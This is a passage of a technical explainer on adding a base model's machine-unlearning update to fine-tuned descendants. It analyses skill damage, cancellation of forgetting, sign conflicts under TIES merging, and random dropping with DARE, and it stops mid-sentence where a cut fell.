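# Interference between a forgetting update and a descendant model's own fine-tuning changes

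## Adding a forgetting update to a model that has already been fine-tuned

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. The data to be removed is called the *forget set*. It might contain personal records under a deletion request, a publisher's textbooks, or documents on how to grow a pathogen. Most unlearning methods deal with one model at a time, but a popular *base model* has many *descendants*. These are models that other people make by fine-tuning the base model, which means continuing its training on a smaller body of data until it does one job well. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) counted more than 3,000 descendants of a single version of the language model BERT on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

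When the developer makes the base model forget something, its descendants don't change. They started as copies of the old weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so they may still contain what the base model learned from the forget set. In *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) represent such families as graphs and argue that after a deletion at the root, every model below it should be updated too. Most existing methods must update the models in sequence, which is slow. Their method estimates which parameters matter most for the forget set and rescales them in all the descendants in parallel.

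In a cruder shortcut, the developer unlearns the base model once, subtracts the old base weights from the new ones, and publishes the difference. Anyone with a descendant can then add that difference to its weights. The descendant's owner needs no unlearning code and never sees the forget set, which the developer may have no right to share. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) proposes this operation for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, and for developers who find that forgotten material has come back after further training.

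The forgetting update was computed without taking the descendant into account. Adding it may damage the skill that the descendant gained from fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning may undo part of the forgetting.

### The two weight changes and their sum

Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model. The *fine-tuning change*, τ, is the descendant's weights minus θ₀, so the descendant has weights θ₀ + τ. The *forgetting update*, u, is the unlearned base model's weights minus θ₀. The owner of the descendant builds a model with weights

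θ₀ + τ + s·u

where s is a scaling coefficient, a single number that multiplies every entry of u. McKinney and colleagues use s = 1, the whole update. A smaller s gives a weaker dose, and s = 0 gives back the descendant. The same two differences appear in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) under the names "fine-tuning direction" and "unlearning direction", again with one base model as the common origin.

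Because the order of addition doesn't matter, adding the fine-tuning change τ to the unlearned base model gives the same weights as adding the forgetting update to the fine-tuned model. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tested a similar operation. It took the fine-tuning change from one version of Meta's Llama 3 and added it to another version's base model with no further training. The result often performed about as well as the fine-tuned release of that other version. So τ seems able to work on a different base, but this may not hold for an unlearned one, because a new release normally adds ability while unlearning removes some.

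### Task arithmetic

The idea of adding weight changes comes from Ilharco and colleagues. They call the weight difference that results from training on one task a *task vector*. Here τ is a task vector, and u is a difference of the same kind. Task arithmetic means adding, negating and rescaling these vectors entry by entry. For any model with weights θ and the same architecture, θ + λτ should make the model better at the task and θ − λτ should make it worse, with λ chosen on held-out validation data.

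Addition worked well in their tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which they fine-tuned separately on eight image-classification tasks. A model with two of the task vectors added kept on average 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the two separately fine-tuned models, and a model with all eight added kept 91.2 per cent. Negation also worked. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest CLIP model cut average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control task, fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent. Using a random vector with the same magnitude in each layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but barely changed accuracy on the target tasks, which suggests that the small side effect came more from the size of the change than from its direction. In GPT-2 Large, a language model, negation lowered the share of toxic outputs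 from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent and left fluency on Wikipedia text nearly intact.

Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors from different tasks are usually close to orthogonal (cosine similarity near zero), and they speculate that this keeps the vectors from interfering with each other when added. Vectors for related tasks, such as those for two sets of digit images, were less orthogonal. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), addition depends on this near-orthogonality, and the analogy with ordinary vectors is limited because a network's behaviour is a highly nonlinear function of its weights. Two changes that are each harmless alone can therefore have a joint effect that neither has separately. They may also push the same parameter in opposite directions, a *sign conflict* that methods for merging models are designed to resolve.

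Most of these experiments start from the base model. One smaller test by Ilharco and colleagues is closer to the case of a descendant that receives someone else's update. They fine-tuned a text model, T5-base, on four language tasks, then tried adding task vectors from 427 compatible models on Hugging Face and kept the best vector for each task. Average performance rose from 78.1 to 78.6, so an outside weight change need not hurt a fine-tuned model. However, the owner of a descendant can't choose among candidates, because there is only one u, and it is meant to remove something.

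This arithmetic requires matching architectures, and Ilharco and colleagues tested it only on models with the same pre-trained starting point. They also found that the vectors combined less well when models were fine-tuned at high learning rates, which is a risk when adding u to a descendant whose training history is unknown.

### How a developer makes the forgetting update

Many unlearning methods train the base model on an objective that rewards forgetting. The one that McKinney and colleagues start from is typical. They look for weights θ that maximise

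L(θ) − γ·KL(θ₀, θ)

L rises as the model assigns lower probability to the forget set. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's on a *retain set* of text that should be unaffected. γ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. K-FADE approximates the solution with a few large steps, each computed using an estimate of how sensitive the retain-set outputs are to each direction in weight space. Subtracting θ₀ from the final weights gives u.

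Two features of this recipe matter for a descendant. First, the penalty protects the base model's behaviour on the retain set. When McKinney and colleagues removed hazardous biology knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, the retain set was a sample of Wikipedia text. If somebody else later fine-tunes the model to read contracts, the penalty protects that skill only to the extent that it depends on the same outputs. Second, u can be very local. In that experiment, the method edited only the feed-forward blocks in layers 3 to 6, so u was zero everywhere else.

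The size of u is also somewhat arbitrary. Luong and Chen (2026) point out in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* that losses that suppress the likelihood of the forget set keep rewarding lower likelihood, so the amount of forgetting depends on how long the developer trains. Two developers with the same loss and forget set could publish updates of quite different strength, and s = 1 would then mean a different amount of forgetting for each.

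The other route goes through negation. The recipe in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) is to fine-tune the base model on the forget set until it overfits, which produces a "reinforced" model that knows the material too well, and then to subtract the resulting weight difference from the base:

u = −(θ_reinforced − θ₀)

This formula doesn't use a retain set, so its specificity depends on overfitting having moved the weights mostly along directions that concern the forget set. Whichever method developers use to make u, they can also edit it afterward. For example, *SAGE* (2026) describes a filter that weakens the parts of u that respond most strongly to retained inputs, followed by a rescaling that restores the intended strength of forgetting.

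Some evidence suggests that a vector made on one model can work on another. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) targeted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an image classifier give a wrong label. A vector extracted from a model trained on ImageNet still worked on models trained on two other image collections and infected with the same attack. However, a backdoor is unusually self-contained, probably more so than the contents of a few thousand books.

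### Damage and cancellation

Let S be a score for the descendant's specialised skill, and let F be a score for recall of the forget set, such as the share of questions about it that a model answers correctly. For brevity u now includes the scaling coefficient. *Damage* is the skill that the descendant loses when its owner adds the update:

damage = S(θ₀ + τ) − S(θ₀ + τ + u)

*Cancellation* is the part of the forgetting achieved on the base model that is missing on the descendant:

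cancellation = [F(θ₀) − F(θ₀ + u)] − [F(θ₀ + τ) − F(θ₀ + τ + u)]

The first bracket is the drop in recall that u causes in the base model, and the second is the drop it causes in the descendant. Measuring both drops takes four models. Suppose a base model was trained on a publisher's legal textbooks, which form the forget set, and a law firm fine-tuned it to answer questions about contracts. This example and its numbers are invented.

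| Model | Weights | Contract skill, S (%) | Textbook recall, F (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | θ₀ | 40 | 70 |
| Unlearned base model | θ₀ + u | 38 | 20 |
| Descendant | θ₀ + τ | 82 | 66 |
| Descendant with the update | θ₀ + τ + u | 75 | 31 |

Damage is 82 − 75 = 7 points. The update removed 50 points of recall from the base model and 35 from the descendant, so cancellation is 50 − 35 = 15 points. The update lowers the base model's contract skill by 2 points (top two rows), so the other 5 points of damage appear only when u is added to τ.

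Cancellation can be positive even when the descendant's final recall is zero. For example, if fine-tuning had already reduced the descendant's recall to 25 per cent, the update could remove at most 25 points, and the formula would give a cancellation of at least 25. Reports of cancellation should therefore include F(θ₀ + τ + u). A negative cancellation means that u removed more from the descendant than from the base.

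If F were a linear function of the weights, cancellation would be exactly zero, because u would lower recall by the same amount wherever one added it. The first departure from zero comes from curvature. For a smooth score and small changes, a second-order expansion around θ₀ gives

cancellation ≈ τᵀHu

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. The corresponding term for skill, with the second derivatives of S and a minus sign, is the part of the damage that depends on τ; the remainder is what u does to the base model's own score. Real updates may be too large for the approximation to hold, but it shows what interference consists of. The effect of u on a score changes because τ has moved the point at which u acts.

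### Loss that forgetting entails, and the retrained reference

Some damage is no fault of the method. If the law firm's model owed part of its competence to the textbooks, a descendant that had truly never had the benefit of them would be worse at contracts. The yardstick is the *retrained reference*: the descendant that would exist if the base model had never trained on the forget set and had then gone through the same fine-tuning. Calling it R, one can split the damage in two:

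damage = [S(θ₀ + τ) − S(R)] + [S(R) − S(θ₀ + τ + u)]

The first bracket is *entailed loss*, which any faithful deletion would cause. The second is *collateral loss*, which comes from how the developer made or added the update. If the retrained reference in the invented case scored 78 per cent on contracts, 4 of the 7 points lost would be entailed and 3 would be collateral.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, apply this standard strictly. They argue that "machine unlearning" should mean a result indistinguishable, or nearly so, from retraining without the forget set, which requires removing abilities that grew out of that set as well as the text itself. Their example is a model trained without permission on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model. A developer could teach it to refuse every question in that data while leaving its improved mathematics untouched. If the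 retrained model would lack the improvement, the deletion has failed. Collateral loss can therefore be negative, which is a bad result because the descendant has kept a skill it should have lost.

The same standard applies to recall. The right target is the recall of F(R), which is seldom zero because a model can guess and may have been trained on the same facts from other sources. On TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors, McKinney and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned without 5 per cent of the authors still scored 0.40 on the forget set by ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answers. One standard unlearning method lowered the score to 0.13. That result is further from the model that never saw the data, although it looks like better forgetting when judged by output alone.

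A forgetting update that works perfectly on the base model can still leave a descendant some distance from its retrained reference, in skill or in recall. Suppose the update turns θ₀ into exactly the weights θ₀′ that retraining the base would have produced. Adding it to the descendant gives θ₀′ + τ, where τ is the change made by the original fine-tuning. The retrained reference is θ₀′ + τ′, where τ′ is the change that the same fine-tuning would have made starting from θ₀′. These two changes may differ. For example, the law firm's fine-tuning could rely on vocabulary that the base had already learned from the textbooks, but starting from θ₀′ it would have had to teach some of that vocabulary itself. *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) makes the related observation that, in a single round of fine-tuning, training on forget and retain data together does not produce the sum of two separate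 changes.

Researchers rarely have the reference to compare with. Retraining a large base model costs too much for most purposes, and the records of its training data may be incomplete. For a descendant, researchers must also repeat the fine-tuning, often with data that belong to a third party. Training is also random, so the reference is strictly a distribution of models, and a single retrained copy is one sample from it. TOFU avoids these problems because the model learns the forget set during a short fine-tuning run that anyone can repeat. Where retraining is out of reach, Yoon and colleagues recommend using a substitute and stating what it is, such as a smaller-scale retraining study or a checkpoint from before the model met the forget set.

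For some targets, the retrained reference model is undefined because the target does not correspond to any well-defined portion of the training data. Yoon and colleagues note that this is true of WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. McKinney and colleagues use WMDP to test whether the forgetting update u transfers to fine-tuned models, and they measure only recall. If a descendant fine-tuned for legitimate virology got worse after such an update, no retraining run could show how much of the loss necessarily followed from forgetting the target, so someone would have to decide how much virology the model should know.

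## Sign conflicts and overlapping parameters in TIES merging

Damage and cancellation are differences between test scores, so the descendant's owner has to build the combined model and test it to find them. The owner could try to predict them earlier from the weights alone, by comparing τ and u entry by entry and counting the entries that conflict. This idea comes from *model merging*, which combines several fine-tuned models into one by arithmetic on their weights. The best-known method of this kind is TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues introduced in *TIES-Merging* (2023).

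A parameter is an *overlap* if τ and u both change it by a non-negligible amount. An overlap is also a *sign conflict* if they change the parameter in opposite directions. "Non-negligible" needs a threshold because fine-tuning can change most of a model's weights at least slightly, which would make nearly every parameter an overlap. The usual approach is to keep the largest k per cent of the entries in each vector by absolute size and treat the rest as zero, so any reported rate of overlap or conflict depends on k.

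### The three steps

Yadav and colleagues identify two ways merging can spoil a parameter. One model may have a large, useful change where the others have tiny, useless ones, so averaging dilutes it. Two models may also have useful changes of opposite sign, which partly cancel. TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", removes the small changes to prevent dilution and picks a single sign for each parameter to prevent cancelling. It takes any number of task vectors τ₁, …, τₙ from the same base model.

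1. *Trim.* In each vector, keep the k per cent of entries with the largest absolute values and set the others to zero. The default is k = 20. The ranking happens inside each vector, so a vector of small numbers keeps as many entries as a vector of large ones.
2. *Elect.* For each parameter p, add up the trimmed entries of all the vectors. The sign of the total, γₚ, is the "elected" sign. It is positive if the positive entries have the greater total size and negative if the negative ones do.
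3. *Merge.* For each parameter, average the non-zero entries whose sign matches γₚ and ignore the others. The zeros left by trimming don't count in this average.

The merged model has weights θ₀ + λm, where m is the resulting vector. The coefficient λ scales the whole merged change, whereas s from the previous section scales only u. Yadav and colleagues choose λ using validation data when they have it and otherwise set it to 1.

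### The 2023 experiments

The experiments on signs used eleven versions of T0-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned each version for one task, such as completing a sentence or judging whether one statement follows from another. They used (IA)³, a fine-tuning method that freezes the model and trains a small set of numbers that scale its internal activations.

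TIES-Merging found that average performance stayed about the same when only the top 20 per cent of entries in each task vector were kept and the rest were reset to their starting values. To test whether the signs of the large entries mattered, the paper multiplied each of the top 20 or 30 per cent of entries in each task vector by −1 with probability p, added the altered vector back to the base model and averaged the results over all tasks and three runs. Performance fell steadily as p rose, a drop the paper describes as catastrophic. Flipping the bottom 70 or 80 per cent made little difference.

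This shows that large entries need the right sign, but adding u to a descendant is usually a gentler change than flipping signs. It reverses an entry of τ only where the entry of u has the opposite sign and is larger in magnitude. If the opposing entry is smaller, the entry of τ shrinks but keeps its sign. For example, adding 1.5 to −7 gives −5.5, whereas the flipping experiment would have turned −7 into +7. Each (IA)³ parameter also scales a whole channel of activations, so reversing one may matter more than reversing a single weight in a fully fine-tuned model.

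On the eleven tasks, TIES merging scored 66.4, against 63.9 for plain addition and 71.4 for the separate fine-tuned models. Yadav and colleagues then trained one model on all eleven tasks together and used the signs of its weight change in place of the elected signs. The merged score rose to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. In this setting, using the right signs recovered nearly everything that merging had lost. However, these "oracle" signs came from a model that had seen all the training data. Signs estimated from only 32 examples per task raised the score to 67.7 at best.

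For τ and u, the counterpart of the oracle would be a model trained jointly to do the descendant's task and to forget the forget set, but anyone who could train that model would have little need for the published update.

Yadav and colleagues ran ablations that removed one part of TIES at a time, and the results suggest that sign conflicts matter less in ordinary use. On validation data, the full method scored 74.5 with fully fine-tuned T5-base models and 70.7 with the (IA)³ models.

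| Change to TIES | Loss on T5-base (points) | Loss on (IA)³ models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| No sign election | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Zeros included in the average | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| λ fixed at 1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Choosing λ, the strength of the merged change, mattered more than resolving the conflicts. With λ tuned on validation data, TIES beat plain addition by 0.7 to 3.6 points in all five of the paper's main settings, which covered language and image models. Without validation data, it lost to plain addition by more than 3 points on T5-base.

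All those comparisons merged between seven and eleven tasks. The descendant's owner is combining only two vectors, a case Yadav and colleagues also tested, using pairs drawn from seven tasks on which they had fine-tuned T5-large. Models merged with TIES or plain addition were nearly as accurate as the separate ones, while simple averaging lost about 10 per cent. As they merged more tasks, all the methods got worse, and plain addition declined faster than TIES.

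The best λ for plain addition of a pair was between 0.9 and 1, so both changes could be added at almost full strength. For TIES, it was mostly between 1.5 and 2. This suggests that pairs of ordinary task vectors interfere little, but both vectors in each pair came from training a model to add a skill rather than remove one.

### TIES applied to a fine-tuning change and a forgetting update

With two vectors, the three steps reduce to a short rule. Let a and b be the entries of τ and u at some parameter after trimming.

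- If a and b have opposite signs, TIES keeps the larger one whole and discards the smaller, because the sign of a + b is the sign of the larger.
- If they have the same sign, the result is (a + b)/2.
- If only one of them is non-zero, TIES keeps it unchanged.

The table applies the rule to six parameters with invented values, in thousandths. Trimming keeps the four largest entries of each vector instead of the top 20 per cent, which would leave too few to compare. Brackets mark the trimmed entries. Both methods use full strength (s = 1 and λ = 1).

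| Parameter | τ | u | Plain addition, τ + u | TIES | TIES result minus τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8 | (+0.2) | +8.2 | +8 | 0 |
| 2 | +6 | +2 | +8 | +4 | −2 |
| 3 | −7 | +1.5 | −5.5 | −7 | 0 |
| 4 | +2 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| 5 | (+0.5) | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 6 | (−0.3) | (+0.1) | −0.2 | 0 | +0.3 |

The last column shows how far each weight moves when the owner replaces the descendant with the merged model. Under plain addition, each weight always moves by u.

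Parameters 3 and 4 are the sign conflicts. At parameter 3 the fine-tuning change is larger, so TIES preserves it in full and the forgetting update has no effect. At parameter 4 the forgetting update is larger, so TIES keeps it and discards the fine-tuning change. Plain addition instead weakens the fine-tuning change at parameter 3 and leaves a small net change of −1 at parameter 4.

When many models are merged, the sign election works like a vote weighted by size, so several moderate entries can outweigh one large one. When only two models are merged and their signs conflict, the larger entry determines the sign, and the size of u can depend on how long the developer trained.

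If u is small throughout, trimming doesn't remove it, because trimming ranks the entries of u only against each other. The sign election, however, compares the magnitudes of u's entries with those of τ. If every kept entry of τ is larger in magnitude than the kept entries of u, the merge discards the forgetting update wherever their signs conflict.

TIES can also reverse the forgetting update where the two changes have the same sign. At parameter 2 both changes are positive and their sum is +8, but TIES returns their average, +4. This moves the descendant's weight by −2, although the forgetting update was +2. The same reversal happens wherever the two changes agree in sign and u is smaller, because their average is then smaller than the descendant's own change. A small forgetting update is therefore applied in full only at parameters that fine-tuning barely changed.

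Doubling λ restores the sum at parameter 2, but it also turns +8 into +16 at parameter 1 and −7 into −14 at parameter 3. The tuned values of 1.5 to 2 in the two-task experiments look like a compromise between these errors, and part of the increase may make up for what trimming removed.

The owner could instead scale up u by a factor s before merging, but the effect is abrupt. At parameter 3, TIES returns −7 for any s below about 4.67. Just above that value, u has the larger entry and the result jumps to about +7, whereas plain addition passes smoothly through zero. An owner who raises s to strengthen the forgetting would reverse some of the descendant's larger entries outright, which is close to what the flipping experiment did.

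### How much conflict to expect by chance

Even unrelated vectors produce sign conflicts. Suppose the positions of the large entries are independent in τ and u, and positive and negative signs are equally likely. If trimming keeps a share p of the entries of τ and a share q of the entries of u, the expected overlap is pq of all parameters. Half of these will conflict, which is p/2 of the kept entries of u.

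| Kept in τ (%) | Kept in u (%) | Overlap, % of all parameters | Conflict, % of all parameters | Conflict, % of kept entries of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |

At TIES's default setting, two unrelated vectors overlap on 4 per cent of parameters and conflict on 2 per cent. A measured conflict rate is informative to the extent that it differs from the rate in the matching row.

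By the same yardstick, a small u can lose only a few of its trimmed entries in sign elections. Even if u lost every conflict, TIES would discard only a tenth of the entries that survived trimming. Another tenth would agree in sign with τ and be averaged with its entries, and the remaining 80 per cent would reach the merged model unchanged. Trimming removes far more of u, because it discards the smallest four-fifths of its entries. Yadav and colleagues found this harmless for vectors that add a skill. It may not be harmless for a vector that removes knowledge, whose effect could depend on many small changes acting together.

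Some forgetting updates are zero in most of the model, like the one that McKinney and colleagues confined to four layers. If the edited layers held a tenth of the model's parameters, trimming u to the top 20 per cent of all parameters would remove nothing. Assuming that fine-tuning spreads its large entries evenly over the model, chance would then give an overlap of 2 per cent and a conflict rate of 1 per cent of all parameters, though a tenth of u would still be in conflict. The overlap would be higher if the descendant's training had concentrated on the same layers, so it's better to count layer by layer.

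Chance also explains why Yadav and colleagues (2023) found that conflicts become more frequent as the number of merged models grows from two to eleven. If the task vectors were independent and each kept 20 per cent of its values after trimming, the share of parameters with at least one sign disagreement would rise from 2 per cent for two models to about 46 per cent for eleven. The rise alone is therefore not evidence that the tasks compete.

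The TIES paper also compares ten public versions of BERT for each of three language tasks, and finds about as much sign conflict between models trained on the same task as between models trained on different tasks. A possible explanation it gives is that a large network contains many sets of parameters that could do the same job, so separate training runs push the same parameter in different directions. If so, two models could change many parameters in opposite directions and still behave the same way.

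### Measured conflict rates

The clearest recent measurement of sign conflicts compares two vectors of very different size, which may resemble a large τ and a small u. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset. One copy went through supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked answers, and the other through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The supervised vector was about 30 times larger by Euclidean norm. With no trimming, the two vectors had opposite signs at 44.91 per cent of parameters.

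Yuan and colleagues call this severe interference, although two unrelated vectors would disagree in sign on 50 per cent of their entries. These two vectors therefore agree slightly more than chance predicts, unless entries that stayed at exactly zero account for the difference. When they kept only the top 10 per cent of the reinforcement-learning vector, 48.33 per cent of those entries conflicted with the full supervised vector. Trimming the supervised vector to its top 10 per cent as well reduced this to 7.1 per cent.

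They conclude that many conflicts involve small, unimportant entries. This may be right, but the conflict rate between unrelated vectors would fall almost as much, from 50 to 5 per cent, simply because trimming leaves fewer positions where both vectors have nonzero entries. Chance does not explain the gap between the observed 7.1 per cent and the expected 5 per cent. Either the large entries coincided more often than expected, or they disagreed more often where they coincided. Distinguishing these cases requires the overlap rate as well as the conflict rate.

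Such a count also gives every conflict the same weight. If one entry is 30 times larger than the other, plain addition reduces the larger entry by about 3 per cent, but this counts the same as a complete reversal. To assess the risk to τ, an owner therefore also needs to record how large u is at the conflicting parameters.

The rate of sign conflicts depends partly on how a descendant was trained. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) compares language models trained on different tasks and finds fewer sign conflicts between those trained by reinforcement learning than between those trained by supervised fine-tuning, with the clearest difference among the largest entries. The location of those entries in the model also matters. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the supervised vector had very few of its largest entries in the output layer, while the reinforcement-learning vector had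 rather more there. A single conflict rate for a whole model can hide such differences between layers.

No published work seems to count sign conflicts, parameter by parameter, between a forgetting update and an ordinary fine-tuning change. *CATA* (2026) applies the definition, but to pairs of unlearning vectors made for successive deletion requests. The closest evidence is in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, which compares the overall directions of updates. It finds that, on the WMDP questions, two unlearning methods produced updates pointing opposite to the fine-tuning direction.

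Opposite directions suggest a conflict rate above 50 per cent before trimming, although perhaps not far above it. If the paired entries of two vectors follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero, the expected rate is

conflict rate = arccos(c)/π

where c is their cosine similarity and the angle is in radians. Orthogonal vectors have c = 0 and a rate of 50 per cent. With c = −0.2 the rate would be about 56 per cent, and with c = +0.2 about 44. Real weight changes need not follow a normal distribution, so this is only a rough conversion. It does mean that a conflict rate near one half is compatible with the near-orthogonality that Ilharco and colleagues thought helpful for adding task vectors.

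An owner who has both vectors can do the count directly, with one pass through the weights. To make the result comparable with other measurements, the owner should report how many entries were kept in each vector and the denominator of the percentage.

### Later comparisons on larger models

The 2023 experiments used models that are small by current standards. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024), two of the same researchers and others ran 384 merges of Google's PaLM-2 models, with 1 to 64 billion parameters. Each merge combined two to eight models fine-tuned for different kinds of task. The researchers compared averaging, plain addition, TIES, and TIES preceded by DARE, a method that drops entries at random.

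On the 64-billion-parameter models that had been instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests in general), all four methods performed about equally well, however many models were merged. Yadav and colleagues suggest that such models have far more parameters than a small fine-tuning dataset needs, so resolving interference makes less difference. Whether the base model had been instruction-tuned mattered more. When they merged eight 8-billion-parameter models by plain addition, the merged model kept 86 per cent of the specialists' performance if the base was instruction-tuned and only 39 per cent if it was not. With two models, the figures were 91 and 66 per cent.

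In a more recent comparison, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) collected twelve public descendants of each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They merged between two and twelve descendants at a time, using 15 random subsets for most group sizes, and tested the results on 16 general benchmarks. Plain addition was the only method that reliably improved on the base model, and only once it combined a moderate number of descendants. Its average gain was generally under 1 per cent. TIES scored close to the base model.

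The settings partly explain this result. Hitit and colleagues ran plain addition at λ = 1 but TIES at λ = 0.1, which they chose in a preliminary search. At λ = 0.1, no more than a tenth of any fine-tuning change can reach the merged model, so a result near the base is unsurprising. It still reflects poorly on TIES, because they could have chosen a higher λ in that search. They also describe trimming within each layer, keeping the top 10 per cent of entries. This would remove nine-tenths of the entries in a forgetting update confined to four layers, whereas trimming across the whole model might remove none. The benchmarks measure general ability, so the experiment doesn't show how well any specialised skill survived.

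*SimMerge* (Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues, 2026) tested how merging affects a specialist's own skill. Each merge combined an expert in some field with an auxiliary model not trained in that field, both 7-billion-parameter models derived from one base, and the merged model was tested in the expert's field. Equal-weight averaging gave the best result in 96 of 240 such merges, spherical interpolation (which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line) in 88, and TIES in 56.

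The best method depended on the subject. Bolton and colleagues report scores on a scale where 0 is the auxiliary model's performance and 100 is the expert's. TIES scored 83.3 in mathematics but −10.2 on multilingual tasks, where the merged model did worse than the auxiliary. Averaging scored 69.0 on programming and −0.4 on information retrieval and tool-calling tasks. TIES, averaging and spherical interpolation became nearly interchangeable in merges of three models with 111 billion parameters each, with losses relative to the expert of 13.9, 14.5 and 12.4 per cent respectively.

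This design comes close to measuring damage, since it records how much of one model's skill remains after another model's weight change is merged in. But equal-weight averaging also halves the expert's own change, which the descendant's owner has no reason to do. Some of the loss under averaging therefore comes from this halving and would not occur if u were added to a descendant whose own change was left intact.

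Bolton and colleagues also trained a small network to choose the merging method for each pair. Its inputs included the distance between the two models' weights and the difference between their outputs on a few unlabelled prompts. On the same scale, its choices averaged 65.0 across the four fields, compared with 41.8 for the best single method. The result of a merge can therefore be partly predicted, at least by someone with records of several hundred earlier merges to learn from.

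Yuan and colleagues report that TIES and DARE both performed poorly on their two unequal vectors. They attribute this to the difference in size, which they say lets the supervised vector dominate the combination. The two-vector rule suggests the same, because it would discard the smaller vector's entry in almost every sign conflict. Plain addition keeps those entries, although the larger vector still accounts for most of the combined change.

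## Randomly dropping weight changes: what DARE does and does not remove

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", drops entries at random and rescales the rest, whereas TIES uses their sizes and signs to decide which to discard. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, report that DARE can delete 90 per cent of a fine-tuning change, and sometimes 99 per cent, with little loss of skill. An owner could therefore drop enough entries from τ and u that they rarely change the same parameter. On average, though, their sum would stay the same.

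### Drop and rescale

Let δ be one entry of a weight difference. DARE sets it to zero with probability p, the *drop rate*, and otherwise multiplies it by 1/(1 − p). Each entry gets its own independent draw. The expected value of the new entry, δ̂, is

E[δ̂] = p·0 + (1 − p)·δ/(1 − p) = δ

so the average doesn't change. The price is variance:

Var[δ̂] = (1 − p)·δ²/(1 − p)² − δ² = δ²·p/(1 − p)

If p = 0.9 and δ = 0.001, DARE sets the entry to 0 with probability 0.9 and rescales it to 0.01 with probability 0.1. The mean is still 0.001, but the variance is 0.000009, so the standard deviation is 0.003, three times the original entry.

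A single weight is therefore very noisy after DARE, but a neuron adds up thousands of them. If the neuron's j-th input is xⱼ, the entry δⱼ contributes cⱼ = δⱼxⱼ to its output. The noise in the total has variance p/(1 − p) times the sum of the cⱼ². Suppose there are 4,096 contributions of equal size. If they all have the same sign, the noise at p = 0.9 is about 5 per cent of their total. If their signs are random, they largely cancel, and the noise is typically about three times as large as their total.

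Real fine-tuning changes seem to be closer to the favourable case. Yu and colleagues compared the internal representations of WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, before and after dropping 90 per cent of its fine-tuning change. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 in every layer with rescaling, but fell to about 0.68 without it. The fine-tuning change therefore matters a good deal to these representations, and the thinned, rescaled version reproduces most of its effect.

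### Drop rates and merging results

Yu and colleagues tested drop rates from 0.1 to 0.9, and also 0.99. Their models included Llama descendants with 7 to 70 billion parameters, specialised in following instructions, mathematics or programming, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned on eight language-understanding tasks. Most models lost little performance at a drop rate of 0.9. Larger models generally tolerated higher drop rates. At 0.99, the 70-billion-parameter WizardMath still worked, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions failed. One exception was WizardLM-70B, which became much worse at following instructions at 0.9.

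They then thinned the changes of three 13-billion-parameter specialists before merging them. The paper highlights three gains over the specialists, all obtained with plain addition:

| Merged skills | Test | Specialist alone | Merged without DARE | Merged with DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, mathematics, code | AlpacaEval (instructions) | 67.20 | 69.03 | 69.28 |
| Instructions, mathematics | GSM8K (mathematics) | 64.22 | 66.34 | 66.26 |
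| Instructions, code | MBPP (programming) | 27.60 | 32.40 | 33.00 |

Nearly all of the improvement appears without DARE. On BERT and RoBERTa, adding DARE to five merging methods changed the average result by between −0.03 and +0.84 per cent. If collisions between weight changes were the main obstacle to merging, randomly dropping some of them should have helped more.

DARE helped TIES more. For the instruction and mathematics pair, it raised TIES's GSM8K score from 15.77 to 36.16, although plain addition scored 66.34 without DARE.

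### Where random dropping fails

The size of the weight changes limits how many DARE can remove. Yu and colleagues showed this with WizardCoder-Python-13B, a descendant of Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens. WizardCoder's weights usually differ from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but often differ from Llama 2's by more than 0.01. Dropping 10 per cent of the differences from Llama 2's weights cut WizardCoder's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.41 to 0. Yu and colleagues conclude that DARE works when most weight changes are within about 0.002 and may fail otherwise.

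This boundary is rough because the noise depends on the drop rate as well as the size. But it suggests that a descendant with a long second round of training, for example on a large legal archive, could have a τ that DARE can't thin safely.

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, point out that an unchanged expectation is not enough, because it averages over many random masks and the owner draws only one. They bound the error that a single draw can cause. For p above one half, the neuron's output moves by no more than

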